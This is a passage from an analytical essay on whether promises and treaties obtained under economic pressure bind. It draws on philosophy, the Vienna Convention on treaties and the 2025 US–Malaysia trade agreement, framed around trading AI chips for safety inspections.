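| Saprai | Yes | Yes |
| Injury account | No, because stopping the chips wronged the country | The account does not settle this |

The case against giving the stronger state a right seems more convincing, since otherwise it would profit from breaking its own agreement. But this assumes that it was wrong to stop deliveries. If the country had been secretly reselling the chips, and the agreement allowed the stronger state to stop deliveries for that reason, then restarting them in return for inspections was an offer, and the promise binds.

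The new government may also have reasons to continue that don't come from the promise. Suppose a neighbour that knew nothing of the threat relaxed its own border controls because it trusted the inspections. Chwang discusses a similar case in which Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house. He argues that the promise has no force, but that Charlie's innocent reliance on it still gives Bill a reason to help. The country should at least warn its neighbour before the inspectors leave. It may also have safety duties that don't depend on any promise.

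### When the other party threatens nothing

More often the stronger party has made no threat. Suppose the supply agreement ran out after five years and nobody had promised to renew it. The country is poor, no other supplier will sell to it, and the stronger state offers to restore access in return for inspections.

Chwang distinguishes promises forced by circumstances from coerced promises. Suppose a diabetic who urgently needs sugar promises to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow for orange juice today. She has little choice, but the shopkeeper did not cause her need, and she owes him the money. If he raises the price because he sees she is desperate, Chwang says he is exploiting her, but leaves open whether she must pay the higher price.

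Shipwrecks are the standard example of promises made under pressure. In an essay for AIER, a free-market research institute, the economist Michael Munger discusses *Post v. Jones* (1856), in which the whaling ship *Richmond* ran onto rocks with a valuable cargo of oil. The ships that came to help got the oil on terms worth much more to them than an ordinary salvage fee. The court refused to uphold the bargain, because there had been no market and one side had all the bargaining power.

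Munger worries that if captains know courts will allow only a minimal fee for a rescue, they may decide not to go near the rocks to help the next stranded ship. The stranded captain would gladly offer more, but nobody will believe an offer that a court will cancel.

This is a good argument against allowing only a minimal fee, but it doesn't show that courts should enforce whatever price the rescuer demands. Suppose the risk and trouble of a rescue cost $20,000 and the cargo is worth $200,000. A fee of $50,000 would be enough to bring the rescuers, so enforcing a demand for $190,000 would not save any more ships. A court might misjudge the cost. Munger describes how insurers avoided this problem by guaranteeing a price in advance, when no captain knew whether he would be the rescuer or the rescued.

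The case changes if the rescuer caused the wreck, say by removing the buoy that marked the rocks. He would then have a duty to help, charging at most his costs, and threatening to sail away would be a threat to break that duty. The captain's promise to hand over the oil would be invalid for much the same reason as a promise to a robber.

The philosopher David Zimmerman goes further and, as Chwang reports, thinks an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevented the other from having a feasible better alternative. Chwang objects that such a person harms and exploits the other but does not coerce him. If the same person then pulled out a gun, Chwang argues, something morally worse would have happened, and Zimmerman would have no word for it. This objection isn't decisive, because coercion can come in degrees. To decide whether the promise binds, it seems more useful to ask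 whether the earlier interference was wrongful. A chip exporter that wins all its customers by making better chips has left them without alternatives, but it has not wronged them. One that threatened rival suppliers to keep them from selling to a country may have wronged that country, and a promise it obtained as a result is much more doubtful.

Maintaining someone's weakness is harder to judge than causing it. An exporter that declines to help the country build its own chip factory only fails to end the country's dependence, so the promise probably still binds unless the exporter owed that help. If the exporter pays the only other supplier to stay away, it is closer to the captain who removed the buoy.

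Sometimes a third party applies the pressure. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, gives two cases about permission. They are relevant to inspections because a promise to admit inspectors is partly a permission to enter.

Two cases show that consent given under threat can be valid, but isn't always. In the first, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to do it. Her consent is valid, although the bully had no right to threaten her. In the second, the bully will smash her glasses unless she asks a stranger to pinch her. She asks, but the stranger knows why, and he would still wrong her by pinching her. Dougherty explains that she tells the bystander how she really wants him to act, given the threat, but doesn't tell the stranger this, because asking is enough to save her glasses whether or not he pinches her.

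Suppose a country is about to be invaded by a hostile neighbour and invites inspectors in exchange for chips it needs for its defence. Like the woman with the vase, it wants the whole exchange to go ahead, given the threat. But suppose instead that a powerful ally threatens to cut off aid unless the country signs a third state's inspection agreement, and the ally cares only about the signature. If the third state knows this, it should not treat the signature as real permission to inspect.

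Background injustice usually doesn't invalidate a promise, for the same reason that poverty doesn't. If a colonial power left the country poor a century ago, an exporter from somewhere else did not wrong it by offering chips. The country may have a claim against the former colonial power, and the exporter may still be exploiting the country, but neither shows that the promise was invalid. The answer is less clear if the exporter is the former colonial power and still owes compensation, because it may be demanding a promise in return for help it already had a duty to give.

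### Why a weaker party may want to be bound

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that one of a company's legal privileges is the "right to be sued". This right is useful, though it sounds like a burden, because it lets the company make promises that others will rely on. A bank, for example, is unlikely to lend to a company that no court can hold to its debts.

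The power to make a binding promise probably matters most to states with little else to offer. A rich country can pay in advance or leave a large deposit, while a poor one may have only its word. Suppose a state would earn $40 million by exporting chips, but would suffer $300 million in damage if they reached a hostile army. Without inspections, it puts the chance of that at 20 per cent, an expected loss of $60 million, so it refuses to sell. With reliable inspections, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the expected loss to $15 million, so it sells. If the chips are worth $100 million to the buyer, a buyer that can't make a believable promise to allow inspections loses $100 million minus the price of the chips.

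Inspections may be reliable because the exporter can stop future sales rather than because of any sense of obligation. The promise matters most for a single large sale, after which the exporter has little left to withhold.

The argument also applies less well to governments than to individuals. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the power to promise is valuable because it gives people more control over their own lives, and he adds that institutions need a somewhat different explanation. A government that promises inspections limits its successors' freedom as well as its own. But if its promises ended at the next election, few suppliers would sign a five-year agreement with it.

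Cancelling every promise between unequal parties would therefore hurt many of the countries the rule was supposed to protect, but enforcing every promise would make pressure more profitable. Suppose stopping deliveries costs the stronger state $10 million in lost sales and gets it inspections worth $50 million. If the promise binds, the stronger state gains $40 million by breaking its agreement. If the weaker country can cancel before the inspections have produced much, the stoppage is likely to lose money. Enforcing only promises made under the most serious threats, because those victims most need a way out, would not solve this. As Chwang argues, coercers would make their threats worse to qualify.

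### What making the promise voidable can and can't fix

According to Kiener and Patterson, contract law usually compromises by making a promise obtained through economic duress voidable, which means that only the wronged party can cancel it.

Suppose the deal that restored the country's access also raised its yearly quota of chips. If the deal were void, the stronger state could take the extra chips back by pointing to its own misconduct. If it is voidable, the country can keep the chips and the inspections for as long as it thinks they are worth having. The stronger state must keep its side of the deal unless the country cancels it. Treating the deal as voidable can also fit Gilbert's account, since she accepts that the law may have its own reasons to let someone out of an agreement that really exists.

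The right to cancel does little for the country while it is still dependent, because the stronger state can respond by stopping the chips again. Courts also generally expect a victim to act within a reasonable time after the pressure ends, since carrying on without complaint looks like acceptance. A government that waits two years needs to show that it was still under pressure or that it objected at the time. It might also have to return the extra chips, which are worth much less by then. And there may be no court that both states accept, which would leave each to judge its own case.

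A stronger party that behaved well may also fear that a later government will describe ordinary bargaining as coercion, and so it may demand stricter terms now or refuse to deal. The right to cancel will deter fewer honest suppliers if it covers only specific wrongs that someone can check afterwards, such as stopping promised deliveries.

If the right covered every deal made out of poverty or dependence, the original problem would return, because suppliers could no longer rely on the country's promises.

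## Applying the law of treaties to a deal made under economic pressure

A company can sometimes cancel a contract it made under improper economic pressure, but treaty law gives a government no similar right, even if the pressure threatened the country's whole economy. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Four of its articles could help a weaker state challenge a safety obligation. They cover defects in the state's consent, threats against its negotiator, threats of force against the state, and later changes in circumstances.

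In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States under pressure from American tariffs, and less than five months later its trade minister called the agreement "null and void". The agreement is not about AI safety, but it would commit Malaysia to following American export controls, which cover AI chips. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but the convention's rules still apply to it where they are also customary international law, meaning practices that states follow because they regard them as legally required.

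### Whether the state agreed to be bound

A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign a treaty without proving any special authority, but many treaties bind a state only after *ratification*. In this second step, the state confirms its consent, usually after completing its own legal procedures. Until then, its only duty after signing is to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends once it makes clear that it won't join.

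After ratification, a new government may argue that its predecessor had no power under domestic law to agree. Under Article 46, this argument succeeds only if the breach was obvious to other states and concerned a fundamentally important domestic rule about who may make treaties. Suppose a president ratifies an agreement to admit AI inspectors without a parliamentary vote. If the constitution plainly requires the vote, the other side should have noticed. If the requirement depends on a disputed reading, the agreement probably stands.

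The standard is strict because foreign governments cannot easily settle disputes about another country's constitution. In 2002 Nigeria told the International Court of Justice that its head of state had signed a boundary declaration with Cameroon without the approval of the ruling military council. The court rejected the argument and said states have no general duty to track each other's constitutional law. A state can also lose an Article 46 argument by going along with the treaty after it learns of the defect.

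### Whether someone threatened the negotiator

Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening or harming the state's representative. The usual example is Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia. In March 1939 German leaders pressed him through the night in Berlin until he signed his country over to them. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the Convention, meant the rule to cover threats against a representative as an individual, such as threats to harm his family or to ruin his career by exposing a private indiscretion.

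A foreign government would therefore break this rule if it threatened to publish a technology minister's private messages unless she signed a chip agreement. It would not break the rule by telling her that her country would lose 50,000 jobs if she refused, although she might find that threat much harder to resist.

### How treaties imposed by force became void

For centuries a peace treaty bound the losing side even if the winner had dictated it. According to Rasmussen's *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (2025), the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius was somewhat uneasy about this. Grotius doubted that a ruler could keep the gains of an unjust war with a clear conscience, but he thought this moral defect didn't make the treaty legally invalid. A later jurist, Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, gave a practical reason for the rule. If a state couldn't rely on its enemy to keep the peace terms,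 it would have no reason to negotiate and would fight until the enemy was destroyed.

European powers relied heavily on the rule outside Europe. They threatened the Qing empire with attack and in this way obtained legal and economic privileges in China and control of more than a hundred "treaty ports" along its coast. People now call these agreements *unequal treaties*, but international lawyers at the time considered them lawful.

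The rule began to change in 1928, when the Pact of Paris outlawed war as a way of settling disputes. Sixty-two countries eventually ratified it. If a state has no right to attack its neighbour, it is hard to see how it could gain rights by attacking. Japan tested this when it occupied Manchuria in 1931, forced China to give up the region and set up a puppet state there. The United States announced that it would not recognise changes made in breach of the Pact, and in 1932 the Assembly of the League of Nations told its members to do the same. The Munich Agreement of 1938 then weakened Burlamaqui's argument, because Czechoslovakia gave up its Sudetenland region under a German threat and the concession kept the peace for less than six months.

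The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the Charter.

Suppose a state threatens to bomb its neighbour's data centre unless the neighbour signs an inspection treaty. However sensible the inspections are, the treaty is void unless one of the UN Charter's exceptions to the ban on force applies. One exception is self-defence, which normally requires an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but fear of a model that the data centre might produce in a few years is unlikely to justify a strike.

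The force must also have led to the treaty fairly directly. Rasmussen imagines that one state invades another, the war reaches a stalemate, and both armies withdraw under an armistice. Much later, the two states settle their dispute on terms that give the invader something it had long wanted. He thinks this treaty can stand if nobody was threatening to resume the fighting, even though the negotiations would never have happened without the invasion. The state that alleges force also needs evidence. In a 1973 case about fishing rights, the International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty concluded under the threat of force is void, but held that Iceland had not shown that it made its agreement under such a threat.

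### Why these treaties are void and not voidable

In most legal systems, duress makes a contract voidable. Two of the experts who prepared drafts of the Convention wanted the same rule for treaties. A third, Hersch Lauterpacht, wanted treaties imposed by force to be void from the start, and the International Law Commission agreed with him.

Article 52 makes a treaty imposed by force void, instead of giving the victim a right to cancel it. One reason is that an invader that can force a country to sign can usually force it not to cancel. The other is deterrence. Rasmussen argues that Article 52 protects other states as well as the victim, because conquest is less attractive if no treaty can turn the gains into legal rights. Other states may also have a duty not to recognise what the invader has taken.

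When coercion voids a treaty, it voids the whole treaty, including any clauses the victim liked. Duties that exist independently of the treaty survive, so an aggressor must still stop fighting and withdraw even if the peace treaty requiring this is void. The victim may also choose to carry out the treaty's terms. In 1981 the United States Department of Justice advised that the agreements that freed American hostages in Iran were probably void because Iran had coerced the United States, but President Reagan honoured them anyway.

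However, voidness has a drawback for the victim. A country losing a war may want to make a binding concession to stop it, and Article 52 takes away its power to do so. This worried Burlamaqui, and Rasmussen accepts that strict enforcement may prolong some wars.

It is also unclear who decides that a treaty is void. The Convention provides a conciliation commission for such disputes, but the commission can only make recommendations, which a state that coerced another could ignore. Rasmussen proposes that other states may refuse to recognise a suspect treaty at once, but are not obliged to until an authoritative body has ruled against it. This is a sensible compromise, although the Convention doesn't spell it out.

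### What peace treaties since 1945 contain

To see whether states follow the rule, Rasmussen collected fifty-five peace agreements from forty-one conflicts, the latest from 2023. He started with an existing dataset of wars, added twenty-two conflicts it had left out, and searched United Nations records and other sources for a treaty that ended each one. He recorded which side had used force unlawfully and who received any territory, money, or military or political concessions. In twenty-two cases a court or United Nations body had identified the aggressor. In another twenty-four he judged this himself by asking which side first used force outside its own borders and whether that side was credibly defending its own territory.

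Thirty-eight of the agreements transferred control of territory, but only twenty-four transferred legal title. Twelve of those left the decision to a boundary commission or a later ruling. Five were settlements of the Second World War, and four gave land to newly independent states. In the remaining three, one existing state gave territory to another, and Rasmussen regards none of the three as a straightforward example of an aggressor's gain.

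His findings on other concessions are more relevant to AI safety obligations, since those concessions also concern what a state must do on its own territory. Twenty-four agreements contained military or political commitments, and only four arguably favoured the aggressor. One was the Moscow Protocol, which the Soviet Union forced on Czechoslovakia after invading it in 1968. Another let Ugandan troops stay temporarily in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The other two were the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which committed Ukraine to demilitarise its eastern regions and give them more autonomy.

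The rule may not have caused this pattern. Wars of conquest became rarer for several reasons, and Rasmussen presents the study as descriptive, not causal. His method also leaves out aggressors who kept what they had taken without signing anything. No international body has used Article 52 to invalidate one of these agreements, and no party to one has formally asked for that. The study is good evidence that states rarely write the gains of aggression into treaties, but it isn't evidence of how often they do so with the gains of economic pressure, which Article 52 doesn't cover.

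### Why economic pressure stayed outside the rule

The omission of economic and political pressure was deliberate. Representatives of 103 countries negotiated the Convention's text at the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties in 1968 and 1969. The Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted "force" to include such pressure, while most of the industrialised democracies opposed this. The two sides compromised by limiting Article 52 to armed force and adopting a separate *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*.

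The declaration condemns "pressure in any form, whether military, political, or economic" that a state uses to coerce another into a treaty. It isn't binding and doesn't say that such a treaty is invalid, so a government can quote it in a negotiation or a speech but can't use it to cancel a treaty. It condemns only pressure that violates sovereign equality and freedom of consent, and it doesn't explain how to tell such pressure from ordinary bargaining.

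Del Negro (2017) criticises this result in *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state*. He writes from the standpoint of Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of scholars who study how the law serves powerful states at the expense of poorer ones. He argues that the drafting of Article 52 undermined the idea of consent and helped entrench power politics. He also thinks the article could be read more widely, to cover economic and political pressure that amounts to true coercion.

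The criticism has considerable merit. Losing its main export market could hurt a small country more than a brief naval raid, yet only the threat of the raid can void a treaty. The rule protects weak states from military threats, which strong states now seldom need, but not from the economic pressure that strong states use regularly.

The usual reply is that a wider rule would put most treaties in doubt. Almost every trade negotiation involves a threat to keep a tariff or withhold access to a market, and the two sides rarely have markets of equal size. If such pressure were enough to void a treaty, a government could escape nearly any agreement it had come to dislike. According to Rasmussen, the drafters worried that governments would make dishonest claims of coercion even under the narrow rule. A wider rule would also hurt weaker states, because fewer partners would trust their signatures.

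This reply succeeds against a rule that covers all economic pressure, but Del Negro wants to cover only true coercion, which is hard to identify. For armed force, the Charter provides a test that doesn't depend on whether the resulting treaty seems fair, but no equally general rule determines when a state may raise a tariff or refuse to sell chips. A more workable extension would cover only pressure that already breaks a duty owed to the weaker state, such as stopping deliveries promised in an earlier treaty. It should also make the new treaty voidable, so that only the weaker state could cancel it.

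Even this would be difficult to read into Article 52, because the conference considered wider wording and turned it down. It is better understood as a proposal for new law than as an argument a government could rely on today.

### Whether a later change releases the state

Article 62 applies to treaties that were valid when states made them. A state may withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties didn't foresee the change and the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform the obligations still to be performed.

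The conditions for ending a treaty because circumstances have changed are hard to meet. Hungary argued that it could end its treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube because the political system had changed, the project had become less profitable and scientists had learned more about the environmental damage. In 1997 the International Court of Justice decided that these changes were not enough, and said that the stability of treaties requires the rule to apply only in exceptional cases.

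A country that admits inspectors in return for AI chips would probably fail for a similar reason if the chips became obsolete after two years. The deal would be worth much less to the country, but its duty to admit inspectors would not change.

### What Malaysia signed

President Trump imposed "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, using a 1977 emergency powers law. Accounts of Malaysia's original rate differ. Stock writes in *Malaysia and the United States* that Malaysia faced rates as high as 47 per cent. An article reposted by BRICS Info gives 24 per cent, later raised to 25 and then cut to 19 in September.

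The two also disagree about whether the agreement lowered the tariff rate. Stock says it brought the rate down to 19 per cent, while the reposted article says the rate had already fallen to that level before Malaysia signed on 26 October. Free Malaysia Today's *ART not ratified as US focusing on similar deals with Asean countries* (2026) fits the second version better, since it says the United States would "maintain" a 19 per cent rate under the agreement. According to The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026), Malaysia would also get zero tariffs on 1,711 product categories, which made up roughly 12 per cent of its exports to the United States in 2024.

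According to *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (The Vibes, 2025), Malaysia's trade ministry described the deal as a measured response to unilateral American tariffs, meant to protect jobs and export markets.

Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025, reproduced by the American Presidency Project) would require Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia would also have to ensure that its companies don't undermine those controls or "backfill" them by selling restricted customers what American companies may not sell them. The agreement's main articles don't mention AI or chips, and the text contains no duty to test, limit or report on AI systems.

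This would bring AI chips into the agreement because American controls cover them. It is less clear whether "in force" means the controls that existed in October 2025 or those that exist at any given time. On the second reading, Malaysia would be promising to follow rules that Washington hadn't yet written, such as those of November 2026 on renting out computing power. In return, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it applies its own export controls, but it doesn't have to.

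Another article could affect Malaysia's own AI regulation. Malaysia would not be able to require American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. A regulator could still demand source code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or inspection, such as one into a particular AI model, as long as it guarded against disclosure.

Malaysia had already tightened some controls before signing. The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal* says the negotiations also dealt with AI chip exports, and that Malaysia would enforce stricter measures under its Strategic Trade Act from 14 July 2025. Those measures rest on Malaysian law, so they would remain in force if the agreement collapsed.

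### How the agreement became "null and void"

The agreement takes effect sixty days after the two governments notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agree on. Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026) reports that in early February Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking the agreement against the constitution and the country's other commitments. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the United States hadn't ratified either.

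On 20 February 2026 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers law did not allow the president to impose these tariffs. The White House replaced them with a temporary tariff of 10 per cent on imports from every country. Malaysia's rate under the agreement was then higher than the rate it would face without one, at least for goods outside the zero-tariff list.

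Johari declared the agreement "null and void" on 15 March. CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* records that the government retreated from his statement the next day, then confirmed it the day after. On 17 March Johari said that Washington "hasn't even written to us" about cancelling the deal, according to The Star's *Johari* (2026). RANE, a risk analysis company, noted that neither side had produced a written notice of termination and called the agreement's legal status unclear.

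Applying the Convention removes most of that uncertainty. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had authority to sign, but the two governments never exchanged the notices, so neither had agreed to be bound. Article 46 does not apply until Malaysia completes its consent. If a later government sent the notice without consulting members of parliament, it could escape the deal under Article 46 only if Malaysian law clearly required their approval and Washington should have noticed.

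Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone threatened Anwar or his negotiators personally, so Article 51 doesn't apply. Article 52 doesn't apply either, because a tariff isn't armed force.

The Supreme Court's ruling strengthens Malaysia's moral complaint. Trump had no legal power to impose the tariffs that led Malaysia to sign, so this pressure looks more like coercion than an ordinary refusal to sell chips. But the limits in the emergency powers law mainly protect Congress and American importers. Malaysia would have a better argument if the tariffs also exceeded the ceilings that the United States had promised it in the World Trade Organization. Even then, the Vienna Convention would not void the agreement.

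Johari was therefore right that the agreement didn't bind Malaysia, but the ruling wasn't the reason. An American court's decision about a president's powers doesn't cancel an international agreement. If both countries had ratified, Malaysia would have needed to argue that the ruling was a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, and it would probably have lost. The case was already before the Supreme Court when Malaysia signed, so the parties could see that the tariffs might fall. The ruling also made the concessions less worthwhile without changing what Malaysia had to do. Malaysia's more practical option would have been the agreement's exit clause, which lets either side leave on 180 days' notice.

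### What happened when the tariffs returned

Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026) reports American warnings that countries should not walk away from their agreements. It also quotes Ajay Srivastava, the founder of an Indian trade research group, who asked why governments would keep politically damaging concessions if the same tariff applied without a deal. His reasoning explains Malaysia's behaviour in March better than any rule of treaty law does.

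The inducement soon returned in another form. After investigating forced labour, the United States imposed a new tariff on 24 July. Johari said that Malaysia would pay 10 per cent while most other countries paid 12.5 per cent, according to Malaysiakini's *‘Eksport semikonduktor Malaysia ke AS bebas tarif, kedudukan negara kekal selamat’* (2026). *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reports that the lower rate depends on forced-labour reforms Malaysia has promised. The unratified agreement contains a similar commitment.

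By then Malaysia was no longer treating the agreement as dead. In July Johari said that the government would assess it properly and involve members of parliament before deciding on ratification, The Star reported in *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). On 25 November the United States proposed a further tariff of 18 to 25 per cent over Malaysia's alleged excess manufacturing capacity. The next day the minister who had called the agreement void told reporters that the United States had "promised us a 19 percent tariff rate", according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*. He argued that the combined tariffs must not exceed that figure.

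That claim is weak in law. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* reports that the agreement was still unratified in late November. Even if it were in force, it would not prevent either side from imposing additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices (Article 7.4). The United States is also using the agreement as leverage. Malaysiakini reports that Washington may choose the higher rate if it is dissatisfied with Malaysia's commitments under the deal. The final rate is due in the first quarter of 2027, and until then only the 10 per cent tariff applies.

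Both governments are therefore bargaining over promises that neither is legally bound to keep. Malaysia disowned the agreement when it was worth less than having no agreement, and invoked it again when it faced the threat of higher tariffs. A country that admitted AI inspectors only to avoid a tariff would have similar reasons to change its mind, and a court ruling or an election abroad could remove the tariff while the danger from AI remained. Access to the chips would probably be a more reliable incentive, because the supplier could keep offering it for as long as it needed the inspections.

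## Deciding whether the terms are fair

A treaty can be valid under the Vienna Convention even if one side gets nearly all the benefit. Unfair terms are still open to moral criticism, and they can weaken a safety obligation in practice, because a government that feels cheated will probably do only what inspectors can prove it is required to do.

### How a deal can exploit a party that gains from it

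The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) calls exploitation *mutually beneficial* when it leaves both sides better off, and contrasts it with harmful exploitation such as sex trafficking. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) gives an influential account of the mutually beneficial kind.

Wertheimer judged whether a deal was fair by comparing its price with the price in a competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's special need. A surgeon who charges a dying man ten times the competitive price exploits him, although the man is still better off paying than dying. Wertheimer rejected the more obvious test, which compares how much each side gains. A patient who pays an ordinary fee for life-saving surgery gains much more than the surgeon does, but the patient isn't exploiting the surgeon.

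John Locke used a similar standard in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a town near famine than in a town with plenty. If the merchant sold it cheaply, speculators would probably buy it and resell it at the higher price. But he thought that if anchors normally sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one because he has to pay.

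An exporter resembles the corn merchant if it asks every buyer for the same inspections because the risk is real, and the anchor seller if it adds conditions for one country because that country has no other supplier. Advanced AI chips have no fully competitive market, so an assessor has to imagine a second supplier with the same security concerns. That supplier would probably still want guarantees that nobody will divert the chips, but it probably wouldn't insist on inspecting a hospital that runs on ordinary chips, since it could win the sale by dropping that demand.

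Fair terms don't rule out every kind of exploitation. *Exploitation* (Vrousalis, 2017) reviews theories based on fairness alongside others based on vulnerability and domination. A country that must ask the same supplier for a new licence every year is still under that supplier's power, even if this year's terms are reasonable.

### Whether an unfair deal can be worse than no deal

Suppose an employer offers a man a full-time job at a wage too low to pay for food and shelter. The employer could pay him more and still profit. He has no better option, so he accepts. Faraci uses this example in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* to introduce a puzzle. The employer seems to treat the man unfairly, yet he would be poorer if her business didn't exist. If she had no duty to hire him, it is hard to see how hiring him on bad terms could be worse than ignoring him.

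The *non-worseness claim* holds that making a deal cannot be morally worse than making no deal, provided the deal meets certain conditions. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates, 2022) lists three: the deal must benefit both sides, be voluntary and have no bad effects on anyone else. *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (Barnes, 2013) explains that defenders of sweatshops rely on this claim. A chip exporter could similarly argue that a buying country has nothing to complain about, because the exporter has no duty to sell and the country is better off with chips and burdensome inspections than with neither.

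Some philosophers accept this conclusion or something close to it. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many standard examples of exploitation give valid consent, so these cases are not wrong if valid consent makes an act permissible. But consent may give the stronger party a right to what it asked for even if it should not have asked.

Another reply is that ignoring people in need is worse than we usually think. *Exploitation, Social Justice*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes the economist Joan Robinson's remark that being exploited by capitalists is nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. But this reply may demand a lot of us. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, points out that we seem forced either to leave people to suffer when we would otherwise exploit them, or to accept very demanding obligations. If rich states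 had a duty to share compute with poor ones, an exporter couldn't defend harsh terms by pointing to its right to sell nothing, but someone would first have to show that the duty exists.

A more promising reply is that a party may be free to refuse a deal without being free to make it on whatever terms it likes. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz compares exploitation with giving to a wasteful charity and argues that the puzzles they raise have the same answer. Suppose a donor can keep her $1,000, give it to a charity that will save one life, or give it to one that will save ten. She may keep the money because giving it away is a real sacrifice. But the sacrifice is the same whichever charity she chooses, so it can't justify choosing the one that saves fewer lives.

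The comparison with exploitation is imperfect because the exporter gains less from fair terms than from unfair ones, though it still does better than if it made no sale. If the exporter may refuse to sell because selling would be dangerous or expensive, that reason doesn't justify unfair terms on a sale that is safe and profitable. This reply is weaker if the exporter may refuse simply because it owns the chips. We would then need a separate argument that owners who choose to trade must trade fairly.

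Faraci notes that Wertheimer himself rejected the non-worseness claim. Faraci thinks an unfair job offer can be wrong even if it is better to allow it. The same seems true of many chip deals. A country can have a fair complaint about the terms while its citizens have good reason to want the sale to go ahead.

Deals between states also often fail the condition about third parties. A supplier that gets one country to accept harsh terms may demand them from the next, and weak inspections in one country can endanger its neighbours.

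### How courts decide that a contract is unconscionable

Common-law courts can refuse to enforce an *unconscionable* contract. In 1967, the American law professor Arthur Leff divided unconscionability into two parts. *Procedural unconscionability*, which he called "bargaining naughtiness", concerns how the parties reached the agreement. *Substantive unconscionability* concerns harsh or one-sided terms.

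In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a store sold goods on credit under a clause that let it take back everything a customer had bought over several years if she missed payments on the latest item. A federal appeals court held that such a contract could be unenforceable if the customer had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the store. She might have lacked a meaningful choice because she had little bargaining power or did not understand the clause.

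Unequal bargaining power is not enough to invalidate an agreement. Stone (2024), in *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*, explains that having a stronger position isn't wrong in itself, and that the stronger party may choose not to use it. Harsh terms are usually not enough either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contract law, courts traditionally required separate proof of an unfair process and unfair terms. Around 1969 it briefly looked as though very unfair terms might be enough, but courts soon narrowed that line of cases. They still require some unfairness in the process, though how much varies between jurisdictions. California's courts use a sliding scale, requiring less proof of an unfair process when the terms are harsher.

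Spector (2006) argues in *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability* that harsh terms are evidence that something went wrong in the bargaining. A buyer who agrees to pay $900 for a $300 freezer probably didn't know the usual price. This reasoning works less well for a country with only one supplier. Its government may understand every clause and still accept harsh terms because it has no alternative.

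Seana Shiffrin argues that a court may refuse to help one party exploit another even if both consented freely, much as you may refuse to buy cigarettes for a friend who smokes. Spector objects that informed and free consent normally removes the unfairness. Shiffrin's argument could matter to an allied state whose officials have to carry out the inspections, because that state could decline to take part in a deal it considers exploitative, whether or not the deal binds the parties.

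A court may also change an unfair term and leave the rest in place. That would usually be more useful to a weaker state, which may want to keep the chips and drop only the inspections at the hospital.

Dagan and Dorfman (2022) note in *Precontractual Justice* that striking down a harsh credit term may lead lenders to turn poor customers away, but that this danger is smaller with obscure clauses. Buyers tend to compare a few prominent features, such as the price, and competition does little to improve the terms they overlook. A finance minister may negotiate hard over the number of chips but barely notice a clause that commits the country to follow the supplier's future export rules. An assessor should examine such clauses most closely.

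### What a better-informed party should disclose

Dagan and Dorfman also have a general theory of how people should treat each other before they sign a contract. They argue that each party should respect the other's ability to direct her own life and treat her as an equal, taking her actual circumstances into account. A rule that ignores those circumstances, such as "everyone must look after himself", treats people as equals only formally. The resulting duties must not burden the stronger party too heavily, and they must be clear enough for people to follow.

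The theory departs from an older approach that they illustrate with *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). Organ agreed to buy tobacco in New Orleans after learning, before the public did, that a peace treaty had ended the British blockade. When the seller asked whether he knew of anything that would raise the price, Organ said nothing. Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ had no duty to disclose the news, reasoning that such a duty would be hard to limit when both sides had equal access to the information.

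American law now sometimes requires disclosure when one party knows that the other is making a basic mistake and silence would violate reasonable standards of fair dealing. Dagan and Dorfman cite Kimberly Krawiec and Kathryn Zeiler's study of court decisions. It found that courts were significantly more likely to require disclosure when one party was much less capable, for example because of illiteracy or severe illness, and the other had come across the information casually.

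Suppose a stronger state tells a small country that its planned data centre could be used to train a model that helps people make pathogens. It asks for permanent monitoring, which would cost the country $30 million a year. The country has no laboratory that can check the claim. The stronger state has run tests suggesting that the danger arises only in data centres ten times as large.

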